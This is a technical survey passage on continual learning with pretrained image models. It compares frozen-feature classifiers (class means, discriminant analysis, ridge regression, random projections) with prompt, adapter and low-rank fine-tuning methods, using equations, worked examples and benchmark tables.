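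$$S_{AB} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{AB}\Theta_{AB}^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{AA}\Theta_{AA}^\top)\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{BB}\Theta_{BB}^\top)}}$$

Each entry of $\Theta_{AB}$ is the product of the features of one image from class A and one from class B. The average overlap between classes of different tasks was 0.907 in a ResNet-101 trained from random weights and 0.466 in the pretrained one, and it fell further as pretrained networks grew. With less overlap, a training step on new images changes the old logits less. But in the earlier theory by Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, forgetting is greatest at intermediate overlap, and 0.466 is intermediate. The lower overlap is therefore consistent with less forgetting but doesn't predict it, and Ramasesh and colleagues offer it only as a partial explanation.

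Resistance to forgetting also did not extend to the pretraining task. The largest transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-21k fell from 47.7% to 43.0% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and to 30.2% after fine-tuning on house numbers. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 14.3% after CIFAR-10 and to 0.05% after house numbers. Some of the drop may come from a mismatch between the old head and the changed features. But if the features themselves got worse, later tasks in a long stream would start from a worse backbone than the first task did.

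Two studies found the same resistance to forgetting in robot-control models that turn camera images and instructions into actions. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) warns that conclusions from small networks trained from random weights may not carry over to large pretrained ones. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when such a model learned tasks in sequence by reinforcement learning, with no special protection against forgetting. Pretraining was not sufficient by itself, because the large pretrained model was one of several ingredients and removing any of them brought catastrophic forgetting back.

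### Smaller steps for the backbone

Fine-tuning with a low learning rate helps keep the weights near their pretrained values. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation* (2026), a study of class-incremental learning with pretrained vision transformers, sets the backbone's learning rate to 0.000005 and the classifier's to ten times that, and updates only some of the layers in each transformer block. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes two established methods built on the same idea. SLCA fine-tunes the backbone slowly throughout, and Aper adapts it only on the first task. A low rate works well when the pretrained features already fit the stream, because most of the learning can happen in the new head, but it makes it hard for the network to learn features that pretraining did not provide. In a single pass, the backbone gets only one set of small updates from each incoming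 image, plus any from replay.

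## Frozen pretrained features with and without task labels

A frozen backbone produces the same features for an image at the end of the stream as when the image first arrived. Forgetting can then happen only in the layers above the backbone, and how much occurs depends on how the learner trains them.

### Forgetting in the layers that still learn

De Haan and colleagues froze a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained a hidden layer and a head on top of it, both shared by all tasks. The hidden layer had 100 units for Split CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Split TinyImageNet. They made 20 training passes over each task and used DER++ with 200 stored images as the replay method.

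| Method | CIFAR-10, task-inc. | CIFAR-10, class-inc. | TinyImageNet, task-inc. | TinyImageNet, class-inc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 95.5% | 19.6% | 28.0% | 3.8% |
| EWC | 95.5% | 20.9% | 34.2% | 4.6% |
| Equilibrium Fisher Control | 96.2% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 8.8% |
| DER++, 200 images | 95.4% | 62.3% | 39.0% | 10.5% |
| Joint training | 98.3% | 92.2% | 82.0% | 60.0% |

With frozen pretrained features and task labels, accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 is close to perfect even without protection against forgetting. Without task labels, a model trained sequentially ends up predicting only the last two classes. Freezing the backbone doesn't prevent this, because the classification head is still learning and training on new images suppresses its outputs for the old classes.

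Task labels don't always prevent forgetting when the backbone is frozen. On Split TinyImageNet, the two trained layers have about 713,000 weights, and each new task changes the hidden layer that the old classes' head weights depend on. The hidden layer also changes on Split CIFAR-10, where the trained layers have about 52,000 weights, but there the network only has to choose between two classes, and pretrained features separate most pairs clearly enough that it still answers correctly. A TinyImageNet task has more classes to tell apart, so smaller changes cause errors. Storing 200 images, one per class, did little to prevent them.

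The gap to joint training may overstate forgetting. On Split CIFAR-10, the joint scores are identical to those Buzzega and colleagues reported for a whole network trained from random weights. If de Haan and colleagues took their joint scores from that work, part of the gap reflects the limits of the frozen features.

Removing the hidden layer doesn't solve the problem either. *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (Janson, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of using a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, under an offline protocol with CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. A single linear layer trained by gradient descent on the frozen features ended at 17.7% class-incremental accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole network reached 33.6%. A simpler classifier on the same frozen features scored much higher, which shows that the features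 were good enough.

### Class means

That classifier is the nearest class mean, which iCaRL and SCR also use. For each class the learner keeps a count and the average feature vector, and updates both when an image with features h arrives:

$$n_c \leftarrow n_c + 1, \qquad \mu_c \leftarrow \mu_c + \frac{h - \mu_c}{n_c}$$

A class mean doesn't depend on the order in which its images arrive, and images of other classes don't affect it, so a new task can't damage the means of earlier classes. The learner needs only one pass over the data, with no stored images and no information about task boundaries.

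Janson and colleagues reached 83.7% on ten-task Split CIFAR-100 by assigning each image to the nearest class mean in the feature space of a frozen pretrained transformer. Fine-tuning the same transformer with 50 stored images per class gave 82.5% with ER and 83.9% with DER++, and joint training gave 90.9%. The 100 class means take up 0.3 MB, compared with 15 MB for the stored images. iCaRL and SCR have to keep recomputing their means from a small buffer because their backbones change. With a frozen backbone, each mean covers every image of its class and doesn't need recomputing.

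Class means also work with the kind of backbone that de Haan and colleagues used. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) compared them with DSDM, a more elaborate continual learner, using features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet for both. Class means were slightly better on CIFAR-10, worse on CIFAR-100 and much better on CORe50.

Average accuracy still falls as new classes add means, and the standard measure counts this as forgetting. Task labels here only remove some of the means from the comparison, without changing the classifier.

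### Accounting for the spread of the features

A nearest-mean classifier weights all directions in feature space equally, although some features vary much more within a class than others. Suppose class A has mean (0, 0) and class B has mean (2, 1), and within each class the standard deviation is 3 for the first feature and 0.2 for the second. An image with features (2.4, 0.1) is closer to B's mean. But its second feature is 4.5 standard deviations from B's mean and 0.5 from A's, so the image almost certainly belongs to A.

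Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this by measuring distances relative to Σ, a covariance matrix that all classes share. It records how much each feature varies within classes and how the features vary together. The score of class c is

$$z_c = \mu_c^\top \Lambda h - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Lambda \mu_c, \qquad \Lambda = \big[(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma + \varepsilon I\big]^{-1}$$

where ε is a small constant, 0.0001 in the usual version, that keeps the inverse stable. Hayes and Kanan (2019), in *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*, updated both the means and Σ one image at a time. They trained a ResNet-18 offline on 100 ImageNet classes, froze everything but the output layer, and then streamed the 1,000 classes once. The result had a higher final top-5 accuracy (the correct class among the five highest scores) than iCaRL and another replay method,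 both of which made repeated passes and kept training the backbone.

It also used about a thousandth as much memory as a replay buffer. The 1,000 means and one 512 × 512 matrix take about 3.1 MB, while 20,000 uncompressed ImageNet images, a common buffer size on this benchmark, take 3 GB. A separate covariance matrix for each class would have taken about 1 GB.

Hayes and Kanan note that their covariance matrix is sensitive to the order of the classes. This is because their update multiplies the squared deviation of a new image from its class mean by t/(t + 1), where t counts all images so far, while the exact formula counts only images of that class. Suppose the first two images of a class have a single feature with values 0 and 2. Their squared deviations from their mean of 1 add up to 2, and the exact formula also gives 1/2 × (2 − 0)² = 2. If ten images of other classes arrived in between,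 t would be 11 and the update would give 11/12 × (2 − 0)² ≈ 3.67. The error shrinks as each class accumulates images.

*Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (2026) stores the count $n_c$ and feature sum $T_c$ of each class, and the sum $M$ of $hh^\top$ over all images, where $h$ is an image's feature vector. The within-class scatter is then $M - \sum_c T_c T_c^\top / n_c$ regardless of the order of the stream, and the classifier is the same one that discriminant analysis would produce from all the data at once.

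### The joint solution from one pass

Ridge regression has the same property, and the proof takes a few lines. Give each image a target vector $y_i$ with a 1 for its own class and 0 for every other, and let W be a matrix with one column of weights per class. Ridge regression minimises the squared error over all images plus a penalty on large weights:

$$L(W) = \sum_i \lVert W^\top h_i - y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

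The loss is convex, so its minimum is where the gradient is zero:

$$\sum_i h_i\,(h_i^\top W - y_i^\top) + \lambda W = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain W gives

$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} C, \qquad G = \sum_i h_i h_i^\top, \qquad C = \sum_i h_i y_i^\top$$

The matrix $G+\lambda I$ is invertible for every λ > 0 because $v^\top(G+\lambda I)v = \sum_i (h_i^\top v)^2 + \lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$ is positive for any nonzero vector v.

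Each image adds one term to G and one to C, and both terms depend only on that image and its label. The order of the images and their division into tasks therefore don't affect the sums, so after a single pass W is exactly the solution that training on all the data together would give. The proof needs a fixed λ and fixed features, since $h_i$ must not change after the learner has added it.

A small example shows what happens to an old class. The first task has one image of a cat, with features (1, 0), and one of a dog, with features (0, 1). The second task has one image of a rabbit, with features (1, 1). With λ = 1, the scores are:

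| Image | Cat and dog scores after task 1 | Cat, dog and rabbit scores after task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5, 0 | 0.375, −0.125, 0.25 |
| Dog | 0, 0.5 | −0.125, 0.375, 0.25 |
| Rabbit | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |

The cat weights changed when the rabbit arrived, although the learner no longer had the cat image. The rabbit's cat score halved, while the cat's own score fell by only a quarter, and all three images ended up with the right label. Gradient training on the rabbit alone would have kept pushing the cat score down. Here G and C contain everything the old images contribute to the trade-off, so the learner compares old and new classes, which sequential training never does.

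EWC's quadratic penalty only approximates the old loss of a whole network. For a linear classifier with squared error, the old loss is exactly quadratic, with curvature proportional to G. The argument by De Haan and colleagues that weight penalties can't cancel interference therefore doesn't rule out an exact penalty in this case.

An online learner must be able to predict at any time, and inverting a large matrix after every batch is slow. It can update the inverse directly instead. If $P = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}$, a new image changes it to

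$$P \leftarrow P - \frac{(Ph)(Ph)^\top}{1 + h^\top P h}$$

For 768 features, each matrix operation in this formula takes about 590,000 multiplications, a tiny fraction of what the backbone needs to process the image. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) uses this kind of sample-by-sample update for streaming discriminant analysis, without matrix inversion.

### Random projections

A linear classifier can't use interactions between features. Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, are each either present (1) or absent (0), and a class consists of the images with exactly one of them. No linear score on the two features separates this class from the other images. Adding the features max(0, f₁ − f₂) and max(0, f₂ − f₁) makes the class linearly separable, because their sum is 1 for images in the class and 0 for all others.

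*RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the 768 pretrained features by a fixed random matrix to produce 10,000 new features, sets the negative values to zero, and then applies ridge regression. Without the step that zeroes negative values, the new features are only linear mixtures of the old ones, and accuracy was no better than without the projection.

These are class-incremental accuracies with a frozen vision transformer, on ten tasks of each dataset. Stanford Cars contains photographs of 196 car models.

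| Classifier | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 83.4% | 85.1% | 37.7% |
| Ridge regression | 87.0% | 86.8% | 62.2% |
| Ridge regression on 10,000 random projections | 89.0% | 88.7% | 66.0% |
| Linear probe, trained jointly with softmax | 87.9% | 88.7% | 51.7% |

On CIFAR-100, ridge regression on the plain features came within a point of a probe trained on all tasks at once, so learning in sequence with a squared error cost very little. The probe isn't an upper limit, as the Cars column shows. Class means were weakest there, probably because different car models share most of their features and the means lie close together. Fine-tuning the whole transformer on all the data reached 93.8% on CIFAR-100, so the frozen features still cost about 5 points. (The complete RanPAC method also trains small adapter modules on the first task, which raised its score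 to 92.2%.)

RanPAC's result isn't strictly independent of order. Its matrices are the same for any order, but λ may differ because McDonnell and colleagues choose it again by cross-validation after each task. Without task boundaries, a learner would have to fix λ in advance or tune it at some other time.

### What the matrices cost

The matrix G has one entry for every pair of features, so its size grows with the square of the number of features. Voss, Hale and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank*, count 381.5 MiB for G and 3.8 MiB for C with 10,000 features and 100 classes. In the decimal units used earlier, storage for CIFAR-100 compares as follows:

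| What the learner keeps | Storage |
|---|---|
| 100 class means, 768 features | 0.3 MB |
| G and C, 768 features | 2.7 MB |
| Replay buffer of 1,000 CIFAR images | 3.1 MB |
| All 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images | 154 MB |
| G and C, 10,000 features | 404 MB |

Ridge regression on the plain features takes less space than a buffer of 1,000 small images. With RanPAC's projection, the matrices take more than twice as much space as the whole training set, so a learner with that much memory could have stored the data instead. The comparison reverses for images of 224 × 224 pixels, because the matrices' 404 MB would hold only about 2,700 of them. McDonnell and colleagues point out that G is needed only during training, but a learner on an endless stream would always have to store it.

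The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it is enough. Voss and colleagues reduce the total further, to 35.9 MiB (about 38 MB), by keeping the diagonal exactly and summarising the remaining entries in a much smaller matrix of 840 rows.

### Whether a buffer still adds anything

Replaying stored images can't improve ridge regression on frozen features, because the classifier is already the one that all the images would produce. The large gain from 200 stored images in de Haan and colleagues' class-incremental test on CIFAR-10 came from repairing layers trained by gradient descent.

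A buffer becomes useful again when the learner trains something that two matrices can't summarise, such as a head with a hidden layer. The learner can then store features instead of images and replay them directly into the head, which saves computation. Whether this also saves space depends on the image size. A vector of 768 features at four bytes each takes 3,072 bytes, the same as a CIFAR image and about a fiftieth of an uncompressed image of 224 × 224 pixels.

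Freezing the backbone saves a lot of computation because each image passes through it only once. Ostapenko, Lesort and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Foundation Models*, estimate that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Full fine-tuning with 30 passes over an image would therefore take as much computation as 90 forward passes, while a frozen backbone needs one forward pass plus a little training of the head. Their experiments used feature replay with 26 pretrained encoders on class-incremental streams, with several passes over the stored features of each task. Fine-tuning the whole network with image replay took almost 100 times as much computation and, on average, clearly improved accuracy only on datasets unlike the pretraining data. On every stream, at least one frozen encoder matched or beat the best fine-tuned network. Class means and streaming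 discriminant analysis, which need no buffer, also gave reasonable accuracy in some tests with negligible computation.

Features also compress well. *FETCH* stores the outputs of a ResNet's early layers, pretrained on ImageNet, and trains the remaining layers from scratch on its buffer, as GDumb trains a whole network on stored images. Within 10 MiB the buffer held more raw images than feature maps, because pixels take one byte each and features four, but the features gave better accuracy. Rounding each feature value to one of 8 to 16 levels then saved over 85% of the space with almost no loss of accuracy. Frozen layers limit what the network can learn, though, and on CIFAR-10 with a large buffer GDumb did better on raw images. On CIFAR-100 the frozen layers always helped.

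A learner can replay generated features instead of stored ones. In *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) group the features of each old class into clusters, keep each cluster's mean and variance, and sample artificial features from them while the head and a small adapter learn new classes. On Split CIFAR-100 with ten classes per task, this raised final accuracy to 37.1%, from 9.1% with sequential training. The clustering needs all of a task's features at once, so it isn't a single-pass method. The score isn't directly comparable with RanPAC's because the encoders differ, but it is far lower than what class means achieve on good features, and the clusters need more storage than the means.

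The solutions are exact only while the backbone stays unchanged, because G and C describe features that a changed backbone no longer produces. *DuoCL* (2026) adds every incoming batch to its ridge statistics but also adapts the backbone occasionally. After each adaptation, it must align the old statistics with the new features and rebuild the classifier.

### How much credit the pretrained features deserve

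Frozen features combine two advantages, since they are good and they don't move. RanDumb, the method of *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, separates them by using features that are fixed but contain no knowledge about images. It draws random vectors ω once and turns the pixels x of an image into

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\big[\cos(\omega_1^\top x),\, \sin(\omega_1^\top x),\, \ldots,\, \cos(\omega_D^\top x),\, \sin(\omega_D^\top x)\big]$$

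The product of two such vectors is close to 1 when two images have nearly the same pixels and close to 0 when they differ a lot. RanDumb then applies streaming discriminant analysis, in one pass and without storing images. These are its class-incremental scores on CIFAR-100, with simpler and stronger alternatives:

| Features | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Class means | 10.4% |
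| 25,000 random features | Class means | 12.0% |
| Raw pixels | Discriminant analysis | 19.0% |
| 25,000 random features | Discriminant analysis | 28.6% |
| Learned by a network in one joint pass | Softmax head | 33.0% |
| Pretrained vision transformer, frozen | Discriminant analysis | 86.8% |

With the same classifier, pretrained features scored 58 points higher than random ones, so the high accuracies in this section are mostly due to pretraining. A fixed representation and an exact classifier prevent forgetting, but the classifier learns little from poor features in the first place.

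RanDumb's 28.6% on CIFAR-100 beats many networks that learned their features online, including ER with 1,000 stored images, which scored about 16% in the RanDumb paper's comparisons. The margin depends on which methods it is compared with, and their scores come mostly from other papers. In the 2023 online evaluation, ER-ACE with 2,000 stored images scored slightly higher than RanDumb on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, RanDumb scored 55.6%, below the 61.2% of GDumb with 1,000 stored images.

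RanDumb can also use a lot of memory, even though it stores no images. Its covariance matrix for 25,000 features takes 2.5 GB, 16 times the size of the CIFAR-100 training set. With 1,000 features, the matrix takes 4 MB, the same as about 1,300 CIFAR images, and accuracy falls by 7 points to 21.6%. That accuracy is higher than ER's with 1,000 stored images in the 2026 DLER study, but lower than ER-ACE's and DLER's. This comparison doesn't count the memory used by the networks' weights.

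The RanDumb paper concludes that online training produces worse representations than random ones, but its main comparison changes the classifier along with the features. In the 2023 evaluation, a linear probe on ER's features reached 44.9%, while RanDumb's classifier, which also uses all the training data, reached 28.6%. Training budgets and augmentation differed, but the gap suggests that ER's features are better than random ones and that its classification head uses them poorly. ER can't just switch to an exact classifier, because its backbone keeps changing, which would make the accumulated statistics obsolete.

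Some methods train a backbone on the first task and then freeze it, which falls between using random features and broad pretraining. REMIND, a single-pass method, does this and replays compressed features, storing up to a million of them in the space of 20,000 images. Wang, Herranz and van de Weijer (2021), in *ACAE-REMIND for Online Continual Learning with Compressed Feature Replay*, measured how much accuracy the early freeze loses on 100 ImageNet classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on the first task, froze most of it, and then trained the remaining layers jointly on all the data, so forgetting could not affect the result. Accuracy was 8.4 points below the 81.0% of full joint training when the first task had 50 classes, and 23.0 points below when it had ten. Freezing fewer layers narrowed the gap, but it requires storing larger feature maps and protecting more weights.

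## When the stream differs from the pretraining data

Freezing a backbone limits what any classifier on top of it can learn. If the backbone turns photographs of two car models into the same list of numbers, every classifier that uses only that list gives both photographs the same scores, however long it trains. Random projections can't help, because they are computed only from the same list.

### The ceiling with and without task labels

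Let P(c | h) be the share of the images with features h that belong to class c. The best possible classifier always picks the most common class at h, so its accuracy on those images is

$$\max_c P(c \mid h)$$

A task label lets the classifier give a separate answer for each task k, which raises the limit to

$$\sum_k \max_{c \in k} P(c \mid h)$$

Suppose the images at one point are 40% cats and 10% dogs from the first task, and 30% rabbits and 20% ducks from the second. Without task labels, the best answer is always "cat", which is right 40% of the time. With task labels, the classifier answers "cat" for first-task images and "rabbit" for second-task ones, and is right 70% of the time, though it still gets the dogs and ducks wrong.

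Poor features do more harm in class-incremental learning as the number of tasks grows. Suppose 100 classes are split evenly into ten tasks, and the backbone completely confuses each class with one other, paired at random. Class-incremental accuracy can't exceed 50%. With task labels, accuracy can reach about 95%, because only 9 of a class's 99 possible partners belong to its own task. A backbone can therefore do almost perfectly in a task-incremental test and still be too coarse for a class-incremental one.

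The domain gap is the difference between the pretraining images and those in the stream. A low score on frozen features doesn't prove that this gap is the cause. On Stanford Cars, ridge regression scored more than 24 points higher than class means on the same features, so at least that much of the class-mean shortfall came from the classifier.

### Test classes that the network has already seen

MiniImageNet and TinyImageNet hide the limits of pretrained features because both are subsets of ImageNet. A network pretrained on ImageNet labels has already learned to tell all their classes apart, over many passes of shuffled data. That training included comparisons between classes from different tasks, which the stream leaves out.

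CIFAR-100 is a milder mismatch. Pretraining on ImageNet still helped greatly when Mehta and colleagues left out the classes that resemble those in CIFAR-100. But their comparison doesn't measure how much the overlap adds, and it uses task labels, which hide many of the confusions that poor features cause.

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, argue that ImageNet is meaningless as a test for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They instead used ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contain photographs that ImageNet-trained networks often misclassify, and OmniBenchmark and VTAB, which cover many specialised subjects. They also used ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in unusual styles, so its classes overlap with the pretraining data but its images look different.

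### Adapting on the first task only

Their method, Aper, trains a small add-on to a pretrained vision transformer during the first task and then freezes everything. One version uses adapters, small two-layer networks that run alongside the existing layers:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x W_{\text{down}})\, W_{\text{up}}$$

Training updates only the two W matrices and a temporary head. The matrices reduce 768 features to 16 and expand them back to 768, which takes about 295,000 weights over 12 blocks, compared with 86.6 million in the transformer. Another version trains only a factor and an offset for each feature. Aper concatenates the adapted network's 768 features with the original network's 768 and classifies by class means. Neither network changes after the first task, so the means never go out of date.

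These are final class-incremental accuracies with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The adapted versions trained for 20 passes over the first task.

| Dataset | Classes and tasks | Frozen class means | Adapters | Factors and offsets | Sequential fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 in 20 | 81.3% | 85.2% | 82.0% | 20.2% |
| CUB-200 | 200 in 20 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.1% | 14.0% |
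| ImageNet-R | 200 in 40 | 54.6% | 64.3% | 60.6% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 200 in 20 | 49.4% | 49.6% | 51.5% | 11.0% |
| ObjectNet | 200 in 20 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 56.6% | 8.7% |
| OmniBenchmark | 300 in 10 | 73.2% | 74.4% | 74.0% | 10.6% |
| VTAB | 50 in 5 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 81.9% | 21.3% |

Adapters gained almost 10 points on ImageNet-R from a first task of only five classes. Those few classes may have been enough because a change of style affects all classes alike. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, where frozen features also did badly, neither version gained more than about 3 points, perhaps because the first task did not contain what later classes needed. Training all the transformer's weights on the first task was riskier, and gave lower scores than frozen class means on four of the seven datasets.

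The best version of the method differs between datasets, and a learner on a stream can't try every version and keep the best. The method also takes a lot of extra computation on a short stream. On CIFAR-100, 20 passes over the 2,500 images of the first task are 50,000 image updates, as many as in one full pass over the stream. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, and every image also goes through both the original and the adapted network for its class mean, the total is about five times the computation of frozen class means.

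Aper isn't a single-pass method. Besides the 20 passes, it must process the first task's images again after adaptation to compute their class means.

### Learned prompts

Other methods keep adapting throughout the stream. A vision transformer turns the patches of an image into vectors called tokens. In each block, every token compares its query vector with the key vectors of all tokens and takes a weighted average of their value vectors. Prefix tuning adds learned keys and values, the prompts $p_k$ and $p_v$:

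$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[p_k; K]^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right)[p_v; V]$$

Q, K and V hold the tokens' queries, keys and values, and D is the vector length. The pretrained weights stay fixed, but the features change because every token now also averages in the prompt values.

Earlier methods such as L2P and DualPrompt keep a pool of prompts and select one or more for each image by comparing the image's frozen features with each prompt's learned key. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* found that this selection adds little accuracy. DualPrompt trains one prompt per task but picked the right one less than half of the time in testing. In a single-pass test on CIFAR-100, replacing learned selection with random selection lowered final accuracy only from 82.1% to 81.9%. Using a single prompt per layer gave 82.4% with a quarter of the trainable weights.

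The resulting method, SinglePrompt, puts one prompt of 20 tokens into each of the first five blocks, computes cosine logits and masks the classes absent from the current batch. It stores no images or class means and doesn't need task boundaries. Its main test divides CIFAR-100 into five blurred tasks, where half of the classes appear in one task each and the others can recur. The ablations change one choice at a time:

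| Version | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| SinglePrompt | 87.5% | 5.9 |
| Adapters instead of prompts | 84.3% | 9.1 |
| Low-rank updates instead of prompts | 81.3% | 11.5 |
| Ordinary logits | 82.4% | 10.8 |
| No mask | 51.8% | 48.2 |

The kind of add-on mattered far less than the mask, which keeps new images from lowering the old classes' weights in the head. Storing images could even reduce accuracy. With a buffer of 500, it fell to 85.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 82.9% to 74.5% on TinyImageNet.

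### A prompt for every class

*Rehearsal-free and Task-free Online Continual Learning With Contrastive Prompt* (Wang, Deng et al., 2025) combines prompts with class means. Each class has its own prompt and key, created when its first image arrives. For each image, the learner adds the prompt of the correct class and updates it with a contrastive loss. One part of the loss pulls the features towards the stored mean of their class and away from the means of other classes in the batch. The other part pulls them towards images of the same class in the batch and away from images of other classes. The first part has weight $n/(n+n^*)$, where $n$ is the number of earlier images of the class and $n^*$ is the number in the current batch.

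After each update, the learner recomputes the batch's features with the new prompt and adds them to the running mean. Features from older versions of the prompt remain in that mean, so it is slightly out of date while the class is arriving. Once the class ends, its prompt and mean stop changing. The loss compares a new class only with other classes in the current batch, so it never compares it with a class from an earlier task.

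The tests used ten tasks, one pass over the data and batches of ten, and only ER stored images. The first backbone learned from ImageNet-21k labels and the second (DINO) from unlabelled ImageNet images.

| Backbone and dataset | ER | L2P | Frozen class means | Contrastive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, CIFAR-100 | 53.6% | 29.8% | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Labelled, ImageNet-R | 44.9% | 22.9% | 45.4% | 46.8% |
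| DINO, CIFAR-100 | 48.7% | 11.4% | 51.9% | 55.3% |
| DINO, ImageNet-R | 39.5% | 10.3% | 43.6% | 44.1% |

(ER stored 200 images with the labelled backbone and 500 with DINO.)

The prompts added 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-100 and about 1 on ImageNet-R. At test time the learner doesn't know the class, so it must pick a prompt by its key, and it picked the right one about 1% of the time or less. In a separate run, perfect selection would have raised CIFAR-100 accuracy only from 70.0% to 71.4%. The prompts are evidently almost interchangeable, which is consistent with the argument for using a single prompt. Accuracy was highest with five passes over each batch and fell with ten or more, so one pass leaves the prompts undertrained.

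### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W \leftarrow W + BA$$

For a 768 × 768 matrix W and a rank of 4, A and B together have 6,144 weights, about 1% of the 589,824 in W. *InfLoRA* (2024) adds a new pair for each task, freezes the old pairs and trains only one of the two new matrices, so it requires the start of each task to be marked.

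*Online-LoRA* (Wei, Li and Marculescu, 2024) removes that requirement. It monitors the loss on the stream and uses a plateau as a sign that the model has fitted the current data. It then merges the current LoRA pair into the pretrained weights, freezes them and starts a new pair. This assumes that the network converges before the data change, but it may not have time to do so on a short task seen in a single pass.

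The learner also penalises changes to important weights, as EWC does:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i W_i^2$$

where the $W_i$ are the weights of the new pair. The importance values $\Omega_i$ are average squared gradients on a buffer of the four images with the highest loss so far, which the learner also replays. Restricting the penalty to 147,456 low-rank weights makes it cheap enough to update throughout the stream.

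On ten-task streams, seen once, Online-LoRA did better than the replay methods with 500 stored images:

| Dataset | ER | Online-LoRA | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 49.4% | 89.5% |
| Split ImageNet-R | 41.0% | 48.2% | 76.8% |
| Split ImageNet-Sketch | 30.2% | 47.1% | 63.8% |
| Split CUB-200 (5 tasks) | 31.7% | 41.5% | 82.8% |

On ImageNet-R, a single low-rank pair trained without these protections scored 28.7%. Removing only the four-image replay loss lowered the full method's score by 13.5 points, and removing only the new pairs and the penalty lowered it by 12.

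Final accuracy was still far below joint training on every dataset, and forgetting on CIFAR-100 was 41.7 points. On the CORe50 object dataset, where every task contains all the classes, the same method reached 93.7%, close to the 95.6% of joint training. Low-rank updates can evidently learn in one pass, so much of the accuracy lost in the class-incremental setting probably comes from the shared head. Wei and colleagues don't mask the loss, and the SinglePrompt ablations suggest that this can lower accuracy considerably.

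### When stored class means go out of date

A method that classifies by stored class means can also make errors if its features keep changing, because the means become outdated. Suppose class X has a mean of (1, 1) and class Y a mean of (0, 1), and training on a new task then halves the first feature of every image. Images of X now lie around (0.5, 1), halfway between the stored means, so the classifier mislabels about half of them, even though the new features still separate X from Y.

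Rao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers*, correct the means without old images. They fine-tune one set of low-rank weights through all the tasks and keep a mean and a covariance matrix for each class. After each task, they pass its images through the network from before the task and the network from after it, and collect the two sets of normalised features as the columns of $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$. The best linear map from one to the other is

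$$A = F_{\text{new}} F_{\text{old}}^\top \left(F_{\text{old}} F_{\text{old}}^\top + \gamma I\right)^{-1}$$

where γ is a small constant. The map then updates the statistics of every old class:

$$\mu_c \leftarrow A\mu_c, \qquad \Sigma_c \leftarrow A\,\Sigma_c A^\top$$

Finally, they draw artificial features from these corrected distributions and retrain the head on all classes together.

In the example, the correct map halves the first feature and leaves the second unchanged, which moves the mean of X to (0.5, 1). The formula can estimate this map from the new task's images only if their first feature varies. If that feature is zero in all of them, the formula sets it to zero for the old classes too, and the mean of X becomes equal to the mean of Y. Some feature directions necessarily have no data when a task has fewer images than features, as in Split CUB-200 with ten tasks, which has about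 600 training images per task for the transformer's 768 features. The method therefore blends A with the identity matrix, more strongly when a task has few images, so that features partly keep their old values in directions without data.

A linear map left large errors in the individual features, and a fully nonlinear one overfitted and did worse, so Rao and colleagues also tried a mixture of the two. With the correction and a penalty on changes in the features, final accuracy on four datasets, each split into ten tasks, ranged from 3.3 points below joint training to 0.5 points above it. Online-LoRA's class-incremental scores were 17 to 41 points below joint training. But the correction needs task boundaries, a copy of the old network and another pass over each task's images.

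Two other methods try to prevent the drift. *CL-LoRA* (He, Duan and Zhu, 2025) shares one low-rank pair across the early blocks, training only one of its matrices, and gives the later blocks a new pair for each task. A penalty holds the shared part steady. The method stores each class mean as computed with the pair for that class's task, so at test time it has to run an image through the later blocks once per task. *Anchor Behavior, Not Parameters* (Bui, Dang and colleagues, 2026) trains one shared prompt and stores the mean and variance of each class's average query vector, which takes about 3.7 MB for 100 classes. While learning a new task, it samples artificial queries from these statistics and penalises any change in what each prompt token contributes to the attention output, so the prompt's parameters can change as long as its effect on old classes stays the same.

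| Method | What learns after the first task | How it limits drift | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aper | Nothing | Frozen features | No |
| SinglePrompt | One prompt per block, head | Stores no class means | Yes |
| Contrastive prompts | Prompts and keys of arriving classes | Prompt stops changing when its class ends | Yes |
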